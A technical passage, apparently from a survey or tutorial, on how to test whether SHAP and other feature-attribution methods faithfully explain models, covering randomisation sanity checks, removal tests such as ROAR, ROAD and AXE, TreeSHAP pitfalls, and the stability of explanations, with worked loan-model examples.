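The result was mixed because randomising even the top layers destroyed the signed rank order of the scores, but the maps still looked like the original image. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's summed gradient by the difference between the pixel and its reference value. With a black reference image, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned, so a white digit on a black background stays visible even in a random network's map.

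SHAP with a single reference example has the same property. A feature equal to its reference value scores 0 in any model, because swapping the two changes nothing. A SHAP map that traces the outline of a digit is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned to recognise digits. The scores do depend on the weights, though. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that DeepLift SHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks, was sensitive to randomisation (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, 2021).

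### What the critics found

Some of the 2018 failures may have come from the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. An untrained network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it too. The two networks' saliency maps could then be similar and both correct.

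Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on parts of the image that an untrained one wouldn't. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. After they fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy, guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph, whereas with an untrained network it highlighted both. They judged these maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Still, maps that differ this much between two models must depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the sanity check may be too weak for choosing between methods.

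Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that noise gets excellent scores, because SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and two maps of independent noise don't vary together. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradients scored so well in 2018.

The other problem is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers as trained. Suppose the lower layers don't respond to the lake behind a fish. Random layers above them can't make the network respond to it, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its outputs for 1,000 classes stayed significantly correlated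 with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

They accept that explanations should depend on the model's weights. They advise using the test to check whether randomisation changes an explanation at all, not to rank methods by the size of the change.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Their first version reduces noise by averaging the explanations of 50 slightly altered copies of the image before making any comparison. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

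Their second version replaces the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the pixel scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. A faithful method should have a positive $q$. A method that always returns random noise would get a $q$ of about 0, so it no longer gets the best score. Using $q$ requires a new assumption, that a random network should have a more complex explanation than a trained one. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none produced maps as complex as fully random ones.

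*qZACH-ViT* (2026) confirms that the result of a randomisation check depends heavily on the similarity measure. One method's maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure by that measure, but their rank correlation was negative and their top-scoring tenths overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is almost always high when all the scores are positive and of similar size. For two pixels scored (10, 11) before and (11, 10) after, it is 0.995 even though the order has reversed.

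*GNN-VIEW* (2026), on models of the Earth's weather and climate, compares the trained network's explanations with those of random networks. It also compares the random networks' explanations with each other, which gives the baseline needed to judge whether a given similarity is high or low. The trained network's explanations were less like the random ones than the random ones were like each other.

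Other researchers now use the test only in a limited way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges the test's published shortcomings. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains a weather forecasting model, uses it to check the implementation and cautions that passing it doesn't establish scientific validity.

### Four checks for SHAP on tabular data

Exact marginal SHAP usually passes the weight test, because it is calculated entirely from the model's outputs and scrambling the weights normally changes those outputs. A bank explaining a loan model with 60 columns would learn more from four other checks.

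| Check | Procedure | Expected result | Faults it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Add up one applicant's scores and compare the total with the prediction minus the base value | Equal, apart from rounding | The software explained a different output or model, or used different background data, from what the user thinks |
| Unread feature | Give the explainer an extra column that the model never receives | 0 under marginal SHAP | Wrong value function, misaligned columns, too few samples |
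| Random column | Add columns of noise, retrain the model and rank the features | Noise near the bottom | A model that has fitted noise, or an explainer that credits unused features |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the outcomes, retrain, and repeat the SHAP analysis several times | Lower scores and a different ranking | A ranking that reflects the format of the columns |

#### Additivity

The additivity check applies the efficiency axiom. Suppose a loan model reports a probability of 0.77, while the base value is −0.4 and the scores add up to 1.6. The total is 1.2, not 0.77, so the check fails. The software probably explained the model's log-odds, a scale many classifiers use for their calculations. Log-odds of 1.2 correspond to a probability of 0.77. The scores may be accurate, but a loan officer would be wrong to read a score of 0.3 as 30 percentage points.

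*GeoXplain* applies the same check to integrated gradients by comparing the summed scores with the change in the model's output. Passing this check is less informative for KernelSHAP, which forces its estimates to add up to the right total.

#### An unread feature

For the second check, the bank can write a short wrapper that accepts 61 columns, discards the last one and passes the rest to the model. The dummy axiom then requires a marginal SHAP value of 0 for the last column.

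The check is more demanding if the extra column is a copy of an important feature, such as income. The copy should score 0 under marginal SHAP, but would normally receive some of income's credit under conditional SHAP. Users can therefore run this check to find out which version their software computes.

With KernelSHAP, sampling error may move the score slightly away from 0, and the size of the score gives a rough estimate of that error. Regularisation can hide the error by setting a small score to exactly 0, so the user should switch it off first.

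#### A random column

The model never receives the unread column, but it may learn to use the random column, which the bank adds before training. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) reports that SHAP gave exactly 0 to features that a model didn't use and non-zero scores to random features in a random forest.

Two invented models show the difference. Each takes two yes-or-no inputs, the borrower's default record and a coin flip. The first model adds 0.9 for a clean record and 0.1 for heads, and the second adds 0.5 for each. The average absolute SHAP values for the record and the coin flip are 0.45 and 0.05 in the first model, and 0.25 and 0.25 in the second. The coin flip therefore ties for first place in the second model. That ranking is correct because half of the model's output depends on the coin flip, so the bank needs to improve the model rather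 than the explainer.

Overfitted models can rely on meaningless features, because a decision tree with enough splits can separate its training cases by almost any column. In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), Loecher trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic and included the passengers' ID numbers as a feature. SHAP gave the ID a non-zero importance. Loecher argued that this would violate missingness, but if the forest split on the ID, neither missingness nor the dummy axiom requires its importance to be zero.

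To find out whether the model or the explainer is at fault, the bank can vary the noise column while holding everything else fixed. If the predictions change, the model uses the noise. If they never change and marginal SHAP still gives the column a substantial score, the explainer is wrong. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured this kind of response in two models pre-trained to make predictions from tables. The models responded about ten times more strongly to relevant or original columns than to added null ones, so small scores for noise are normal.

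The bank should add several noise columns of each kind, continuous and yes-or-no, because a single column's rank depends partly on luck and partly on its format. A tree can split an ID number in hundreds of places but a yes-or-no column in only one. The bank should therefore compare income with continuous noise, since income could outrank coin flips just by having more places to split.

Some researchers adjust the SHAP values instead. Loecher traced the passenger ID's importance to mixing cases a tree was trained on with cases it had not seen, and calculated SHAP values separately for each group. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) lowers the scores of features whose importance is unstable, which reduces the credit given to uninformative features with many values. Such adjustments can make a ranking better at identifying informative features, but they can also make it describe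 the model less accurately, since a forest that splits on passenger ID does use it.

#### Shuffled labels

The fourth check uses shuffling to remove every real relation between the features and the outcome, so any importance a feature still has must come from chance or from its format. The ranking should at least change, but the amount of credit each feature receives after shuffling is more informative.

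*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) applied this check to models that predict which mutated protein fragments from tumours would provoke an immune response. The study refitted each type of model on shuffled data five times and used the share of total SHAP importance that each feature received in these runs as its reference value. Only importance above that value could count as real information.

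The gene that a fragment came from failed the test, because its apparent importance was no higher than a meaningless column's would be. The importance of HLA type, which describes the molecules that display fragments to the immune system, was the only SHAP result in the study to pass. HLA type had 31 variants with about six fragments each. The result held across six kinds of model, and every kind performed worse when the researchers removed HLA type and retrained.

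Shares can mislead because they always add up to 100%, even if a model has learned almost nothing. If a model trained on shuffled labels predicts nearly the same value for everyone, all its SHAP values are tiny, but one feature could still have 40% of the total. Reporting the average absolute scores alongside the shares shows when the values are tiny. The random-against-random comparison in *GNN-VIEW* is also useful. If the rankings from different shuffles are very similar, the format of the columns is probably determining them.

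Even a feature that clears its reference value may only reflect a quirk of how the data were collected.

### Two trees with the same outputs and different scores

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can pass the additivity and unread-feature checks and still give scores that depend on how a tree is arranged. The loan model again approves people with a high income and no past default, but income and default record are now correlated. Of every 100 applicants, 40 have a high income and no past default, 40 have a low income and a past default, and the other two combinations have 10 each.

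Two trees make the same decision for every applicant, but one splits on income first and then on default record, while the other splits on default record first. A training algorithm could produce either tree, because the two first splits separate approvals from refusals equally well.

For an approved applicant, the first tree works as follows. With no features known, the value is 0.4. If only the high income is known, the algorithm follows the high-income branch, where 80% of people have a clean record, so the value is 0.8. If only the clean record is known, it weights the income branches equally, because half of all applicants have a high income, and the value is 0.5. The score for income is

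$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.45$$

and the score for the clean record is 0.15. In the second tree, the two single-feature values swap places, and so do the scores.

| Method | Score for income | Score for clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, income split first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, default record split first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
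| Marginal SHAP, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional SHAP, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP give the two features equal importance, while path-dependent SHAP gives one feature three times the importance of the other. The additivity check can't detect this problem because every row adds up to 0.6.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom et al., 2023) gives one such pair of trees. The two trees compute the same function and are almost equally good by the criteria that training algorithms use, but the top-ranked feature differs for at least 27% of cases. For those cases, the two features' scores are −0.49 and −0.25 with one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 with the other. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair, in which the same feature's scores have opposite signs.

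The example matters to lenders such as Discover Financial Services, the American company where Filom and three co-authors worked, because lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. If the output in the example were a credit score, a bank that retrained its model could start giving some applicants a different main reason even though no applicant's score had changed. An auditor comparing the two models would see different explanations and might look for a change in lending policy that didn't exist.

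Filom and colleagues show that the path-dependent values don't approach either the marginal or the conditional ones, even with a very large training set. Faster algorithms that compute the same values, such as *QuadraSHAP* (2026), have the same problem. In an ensemble of many trees, the distortions may partly cancel, but nothing guarantees it.

Interventional TreeSHAP avoids the problem because it depends only on the model's outputs and the background data. A user who gave the software no background data has probably run the path-dependent version. The documentation that Filom and colleagues cite recommends 100 to 1,000 background examples, so the user can easily rerun the analysis with a sample of past applicants to see whether the ranking changes.

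## Tests that remove the features scored as important

Removal tests try to measure directly whether the feature at the top of a SHAP ranking affects the model's output more than the one below it, which sanity checks don't show. The researcher deletes the features with the highest scores and records how far the model's output falls. If the output barely changes, the ranking looks wrong.

### Deletion and insertion curves

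In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko turned this idea into two scores for image classifiers. For the deletion score, the researcher sets pixels to zero in batches, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the probability the model gives to the class after each batch. The deletion curve plots this probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and the score is the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area is better.

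For the insertion score, the researcher instead starts with a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

For example, a small credit model might output 0.1, plus 0.4 for savings, 0.2 for a steady job, 0.1 for a long tenancy and nothing for owning a car. For an applicant with all four, the output is 0.8.

| Order of deletion | Output after removing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 features | Area |
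|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Least important first | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.61 |

Each of the four steps forms a strip a quarter wide, whose height is the average of the outputs at its two edges. For the first row, the area is ¼ × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1), or about 0.29. Inserting the features in the correct order gives outputs of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 and an area of 0.61.

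The area under the deletion curve depends only on the order of the features. If two explanations rank the features in the same order, they get the same area, even if one scores savings a hundred times as high as a steady job and the other only twice as high. A good deletion score therefore doesn't support any claim about the size of a SHAP value.

These tests are attractive because they need neither a known correct explanation nor anyone's opinion of the explanation being tested. Someone still has to choose what replaces a removed feature, although *Believe The HiPe* (2021) describes the two measures as "unbiased by human assumptions".

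### Why the output may fall for the wrong reason

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything the model saw in training. Removing a feature from tabular data can also create unrealistic inputs, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's output may then fall because the input is strange rather than because it has lost information. Marginal SHAP also runs the model on such inputs.

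Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it. A random ranking of the pixels would therefore have looked very good if it had been judged only by the original network's drop in accuracy.

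*Poly-CAM* (2022) warns that insertion and deletion tend to produce outliers, and replaces pixels with a blurred version of the image to reduce the problem. Blurring makes the input less strange but removes less information, because rough shapes and colours remain. *Poly-CAM* treats visual inspection of the map as the gold standard and the scores as no substitute. Relying on visual inspection is poor advice for testing faithfulness, because a person looking at a map can judge only whether it is plausible.

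### When either of two features is enough

Removing features can mislead even if every altered input is realistic. For example, a lender's model might approve anyone who has a guarantor or a large deposit. An applicant with both would still be approved if only one were removed. Removing one feature at a time therefore gives each a score of 0, although each is enough for approval by itself.

Consider a lender that approves anyone with at least one of two features, and an applicant who has both. SHAP gives each feature ½ if the reference is an applicant with neither. This explanation scores poorly on the deletion curve, because removing one feature doesn't change the decision, but well on the insertion curve, because adding one feature to the reference is enough for approval. The results are reversed if the lender requires both features.

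| Lender's rule | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Both are necessary | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |

The two features are interchangeable under both rules, so no explanation could improve any of these areas. An area of 0.75 or 0.25 reflects the lender's rule and doesn't measure the quality of the explanation. Researchers can fairly compare two explanations of the same prediction by their areas, but not explanations of different models.

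### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) so that the network being tested would have seen images with removed pixels during training. They scored the pixels in every training and test image and replaced the top-scoring 10% in each with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeated this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

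"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested attribution methods by removing the pixels they scored as most important and retraining the network on the altered images. It used three photograph datasets and trained five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, whatever share of the pixels was removed. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of an image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random.

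SHAP was not among the methods tested, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks. On small images, accuracy held up until the 70% of pixels that DeepSHAP scored highest had been removed. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly, while removing the pixels that the other methods scored highest lowered accuracy sooner.

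This is a poor result for DeepSHAP, but ROAR doesn't quite measure what a SHAP user wants to know, because the retrained network is a different model from the one SHAP explained. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than it measures one particular model.

ROAR can give a correct explanation the worst possible score when features are redundant. The copied-feature model from earlier returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$ in the data. Marginal SHAP correctly gives all the credit to $x_1$. But if a researcher removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model uses $x_2$ instead, and accuracy doesn't drop. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed. They recommend testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop.

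Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has a related problem. They generated 16 features that shared a common source of noise, and only four of them also contained a little information about the label. A ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first should have done badly on the test. Without retraining, it looked good because accuracy fell quickly as features were removed. When the model was retrained after each removal, as ROAR requires, accuracy stayed steady until all 12 were gone, which Hooker and colleagues count as the right answer.

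But the linear model they used could exploit the 12 features, because these reveal the shared noise and the model can subtract it from the other four. A least-squares fit would normally give the 12 features some weight for this reason. Removing them then takes away something the model relies on, so the test without retraining gave the right result for that model. The retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

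### Replacements that are harder to detect

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. If a heat map highlights a bird and the researcher blanks those pixels, the blank area keeps the bird's outline, and the network can learn to recognise the species from it. Rong and colleagues identified this information leak in 2022 and proposed ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which uses replacements that are harder to detect.

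A replacement is hard to detect only if it fits the remaining pixels. The test then measures what the removed pixels add to the information in the surrounding pixels, which makes it closer to conditional SHAP than to marginal SHAP. In the copied-feature model, the only value of $x_1$ that fits $x_2$ is its original value, so the output doesn't change and the correct explanation again scores poorly.

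Smooth maps also score better on both tests. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the tests, and the scores nearly always improved. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model and should not improve a faithfulness score.

| Test | Scores improved by a Gaussian blur | Scores improved by spreading each local maximum |
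|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The 81 comparisons come from the same three sets of images and nine kinds of map, so they aren't independent, and some of the differences are small. A simpler experiment suggests the cause is that a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't reconstruct a large missing part, such as a bird's head. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs in two ways, neither of which depended on the model. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed a single random rectangle.

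*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports the same effect. Smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR result to the level of two methods whose maps were already smooth. DeepSHAP's poor result may therefore be partly due to scattered maps. The same bias could have helped the two successful methods in the original ROAR study, since Hooker and colleagues saw that those methods tended to remove whole objects.

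Song and colleagues don't reject ROAR or ROAD, but they recommend reporting how smooth each map is alongside its score. This bias matters less for a loan model because columns in a table have no spatial neighbours, though redundant columns still matter.

### Scoring SHAP by its own removal rule

SHAP also calculates its values by removing features, so whether it passes these tests can depend on the values that replace the removed features. The linear model used earlier, $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, is an example at the input (0.8, 0.6). Both features average 0.5 in the background data.

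| What replaces a removed feature | Drop in output without $x_1$ | Drop in output without $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Its average | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Zero | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The numbers in each row are also the exact SHAP values for that reference. SHAP computed against the averages ranks $x_1$ first. It passes a deletion test that replaces features with their averages but fails one that replaces them with zeros. SHAP computed against zeros passes only the zeros test. Passing either test does not show that the reference suits the user's question.

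The match is looser when features interact, because SHAP averages over many removals and a deletion curve follows only one sequence of them. But both use the same model outputs if they replace removed features in the same way. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) extend the point to a broad family of measures that alter the input. They define an explainer that gets the best possible score on such a measure by minimising the measure's own error. This explainer is LIME under one choice of altered inputs and SHAP under another.

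*Believe The HiPe* reports that its method beat all the methods it was compared with on the insertion metric. The paper says this was expected, because the method builds its maps by altering the input in much the same way as the metric does.

A removal test that uses the same value function as SHAP can still find estimation errors. For example, if a short run of KernelSHAP ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ with the average as the reference, the test would reveal the mistake.

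### AXE: predicting the output from the top features

Rawal and colleagues proposed AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) at the 2025 FAccT conference to evaluate explanations without using known correct explanations or altering inputs.

Like Carmichael and Scheirer, they object to using a linear model's coefficients as the answer key, but their reason is that the key is the same for every applicant. Measures that compare only the ranks and signs of the scores also ignore size, so an explanation gets the same mark whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. These criticisms are fair, but they don't apply to Carmichael and Scheirer's test, whose key contains each part's actual contribution to the prediction.

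PGI and PGU measure how far a model's output moves when a researcher adds noise to the features scored as important (PGI) or unimportant (PGU). Both have been criticized for relying on altered inputs. In a simulated example, small amounts of noise never moved an input across the model's decision boundary, so PGI was zero for both the right and wrong explanations. Noise large enough to separate them often produced inputs unlike any real case.

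AXE uses only real cases. For each applicant, the researcher:

1. takes the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores in that applicant's explanation
2. finds the $k$ people in the data who are most similar on those features, ignoring all the others
3. predicts the model's decision for the applicant from its decisions for those people.

The AXE score is the share of applicants for whom this prediction is right. In the loan example, SHAP ranks income first for the applicant with a low income and a clean record. The model refuses everyone with a low income, so the nearest cases were all refused and the prediction for her is correct. If an explanation ranked her clean record first, the nearest cases would be people with clean records, half of whom got the loan, and the prediction would be a guess.

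The printed algorithm doesn't leave the applicant out of the data. With $k = 1$, she could be her own nearest neighbour, and any explanation would then score perfectly, so users should exclude her.

For one prediction by a diabetes model, with $n = 4$ and $k = 5$, AXE gave SHAP 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. Each score appears to be the fraction of five neighbours that got the same prediction. If so, the difference between SHAP and integrated gradients is one neighbour.

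Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can build a model whose SHAP scores hide a feature it relies on. In their main experiment, Rawal and colleagues used ten models of this kind, five designed to mislead SHAP and five to mislead LIME, based on lending and crime data. All ten models relied on sex or race to make their predictions. The researchers then wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected characteristic as the most important feature and others naming a decoy.

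| Measure | Models for which the true explanation beat the decoys |
|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 |

AXE scored the true explanations between 0.955 and 1, and the decoys between 0.68 and 0.765. This is a clear separation, but the task suited AXE because a single feature determined almost every decision, so people who had the same value for that feature nearly always got the same decision.

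AXE would do worse with a proxy, because it measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, and a copy of a feature predicts it as well as the original. If a lender's data included a postcode column that matched race exactly, an explanation that listed postcode as important would score as highly as one that listed race, even if the model never used postcode. Rawal and colleagues want evaluations to distinguish between models that work differently, but also to ignore what models do outside the real data. These aims conflict when one model returns $x_1$ and another returns its copy $x_2$, because the two models differ only outside the real data.

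*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, January 2026) presents a shorter version of the argument. It recommends AXE for choosing among models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well. Its results table repeats the 2025 figures, so the paper adds no independent confirmation.

### Changing features inside a language model

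*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) avoids the circularity by removing features from one model and explaining another. Xie and Al-Moubayed worked inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters.

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone. The autoencoder in this study had 32,768 features.

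Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes (small classifiers) on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network restricted to 116 features. They used SHAP to score the features' contributions to each probe. Then they changed the features in GPT-2 itself, either setting one to zero (ablation) or adding to it (steering), and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

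The importance correlation compares the sizes of the SHAP scores with the sizes of the steering effects, and the direction correlation takes the signs into account.

| Scores | Importance correlation | Direction correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |

The asterisks mark results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. These figures cover all 116 features. In an earlier run with 20 features chosen at random, SHAP's importance correlations were −0.083 and −0.298, and neither was significant.

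Statistical power explains much of this difference. By a standard approximation, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.26 about one time in five with 20 features and about four times in five with 116. Ten random draws of 20 features gave average importance correlations of 0.264 and 0.189, but none of the 150 tests was significant after correction. This lack of significant results is weak evidence against SHAP, because most of the tests would have missed a real correlation of this size.

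Xie and Al-Moubayed call their main result negative because most of the correlations they measured were not significant after correction. They conclude that importance and direction need separate tests, and that agreement between attribution methods can't replace experiments on the model. They report that four of eight tests of the linear probe passed. But SHAP and two gradient methods give identical scores for a linear model, so those four passes include one result three times. Without the duplicates, two of four tests passed.

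SHAP probably failed to predict direction for the linear probe because its values were averaged over 2,000 sentences with their signs left in. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. The sentences and the background were drawn at random from the same dataset, so the positive and negative SHAP values almost cancel, and the sign of what remains is largely due to chance. The probe's weights keep their signs, and they predicted direction fairly well.

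SHAP values for single sentences don't have this problem. Among the features active in a sentence, the direction correlation between SHAP values and ablation effects was positive but small, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural probe.

SHAP may still have described the probes correctly despite these low figures, and its values for the linear probe are exact. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without affecting which word GPT-2 produces next, and the study can't distinguish this difference between the probe and GPT-2 from an error in the explanation. Measuring the effects in GPT-2 avoids testing SHAP against its own definition of importance, but the result then depends on whether the probe relies on the same features as GPT-2.

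In a final experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what changed the sentiment. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful", SHAP separated the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the AUC was 0.520, close to chance, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The value function may also contribute, because most of these features are inactive in most sentences. Their background averages are therefore close to zero, so a feature that the deletion switches off also gets a SHAP value close to zero.

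## Whether stable or agreeing explanations are correct

Stability can't establish that SHAP scores are faithful. A method that always ranked a loan model's features alphabetically would return the same ranking on every run, with any background data and for every model, but a user would learn nothing from it. Instability can reveal an error, but only for some kinds of change.

| What changes | Can both sets of scores be correct? |
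|---|---|
| The estimator's random seed | No. There is one exact value, so any difference is estimation error |
| The background data | Yes, if they represent different groups. Between two samples from one group, the difference is sampling error |
| The model, after retraining | Yes, if the two models work differently |
| The explanation method | Yes, if the methods measure different things |

### Repeated runs on the same model

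In the loan example, income's exact score for the approved applicant is 0.375. A sampling method could estimate this score by revealing the two features in random order and recording how much income adds, which is 0.25 when income comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. Each draw is off by 0.125, so the average of $m$ draws has a standard error of $0.125/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.025 for 25 draws and 0.0125 for 100. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, or about 0.025 for 100 draws.

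Real models have more features and noisier estimates. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Whang and Stoyanovich (2026) reran the same estimator on the same model and case, using computing budgets realistic for deployment. The explanations often differed substantially, even for high-confidence predictions. If a bank ran the software twice before writing a refusal letter, it might get a different main reason each time.

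Whang and Stoyanovich judge the size of these differences against random explanations, made by either dividing credit or ranking features at random. A baseline is needed because chance agreement depends on the number of features. Two random top-five lists share 71% of their entries on average if the model has seven features, but 12.5% if it has 40.

Drawing more samples can reduce this kind of variation, but an estimator can also be consistently wrong. Path-dependent TreeSHAP returns identical numbers on every run, yet it assigned income an attribution of 0.45 in one loan tree and 0.15 in another that made the same decisions.

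### Different background data

Interventional TreeSHAP has no sampling noise for a given background dataset, but that dataset is usually a random sample itself. When the approved applicant is compared with a single reference person, income's score is 1 if that person has a low income and a clean record, 0.5 if they have a low income and a past default, and 0 if they have a high income. These scores average 0.375 over the four kinds of applicant, with a standard deviation of 0.41. About 95% of random samples of 100 reference people would therefore give income a score between 0.29 and 0.46. With 1,000 reference people, the range narrows to 0.35 to 0.40.

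When all the reference examples have high incomes, income gets a score of 0, and no sample size would bring that score and 0.375 into agreement. The two scores come from comparing the applicant with different groups, and both are correct.

Yin, Lu and Mei (2026), in *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, tested how much their feature ranking depended on the background data. They had trained a small neural network on synthetic data (1,676 records in total) to predict which employees would leave their jobs. Their default background was 200 records from the training data. Switching to a pool with artificially many leavers gave a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original top-20 ranking, and using the full dataset gave 0.99. The second result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because four-fifths of the full dataset was the training data, where the default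 background came from.

### Retrained models and the Rashomon set

Retraining can change the scores without any error at all. Suppose the bank's data contain the copied feature from earlier, with $x_2$ always equal to $x_1$. One training run produces a model that returns $x_1$, and another produces a model that returns $x_2$. They make the same prediction for every real applicant, so they are equally accurate. For an applicant with 1 in both columns, the marginal SHAP values are:

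| Model | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Returns $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Returns $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two models' outputs | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first two explanations have no credited feature in common, and each is faithful to its own model. Conditional SHAP would look more stable here, but only because it gives both models the same scores. The last row correctly describes a model that averages the two outputs, but it is misleading as a description of either model alone.

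The two models belong to a Rashomon set, the set of models whose error is within some tolerance of the best model's:

$$R = \{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of a crime.

Poiret and colleagues tested whether SHAP explanations from different models converge as the training data grows. For each of five public datasets, they selected the three best-performing types of model and trained them on subsets that started at 16 records and doubled in size. They then compared each model's average absolute SHAP values with a consensus, the average across the models at the largest sample size.

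| Dataset | Records | Correlation between sample size and agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 18,876 | 0.77 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 4,240 | 0.88 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.33, not significant |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.86 |
| Student | 100 | −0.10, not significant |

Explanations from fewer than 128 records varied widely. Poiret and colleagues suggest using their method to determine how much data a study needs before anyone interprets its SHAP values. On the student data, the models agreed almost from the start. On the German credit data, agreement fell and then rose, but those models predicted little better than chance, so they hardly count as a set of good models.

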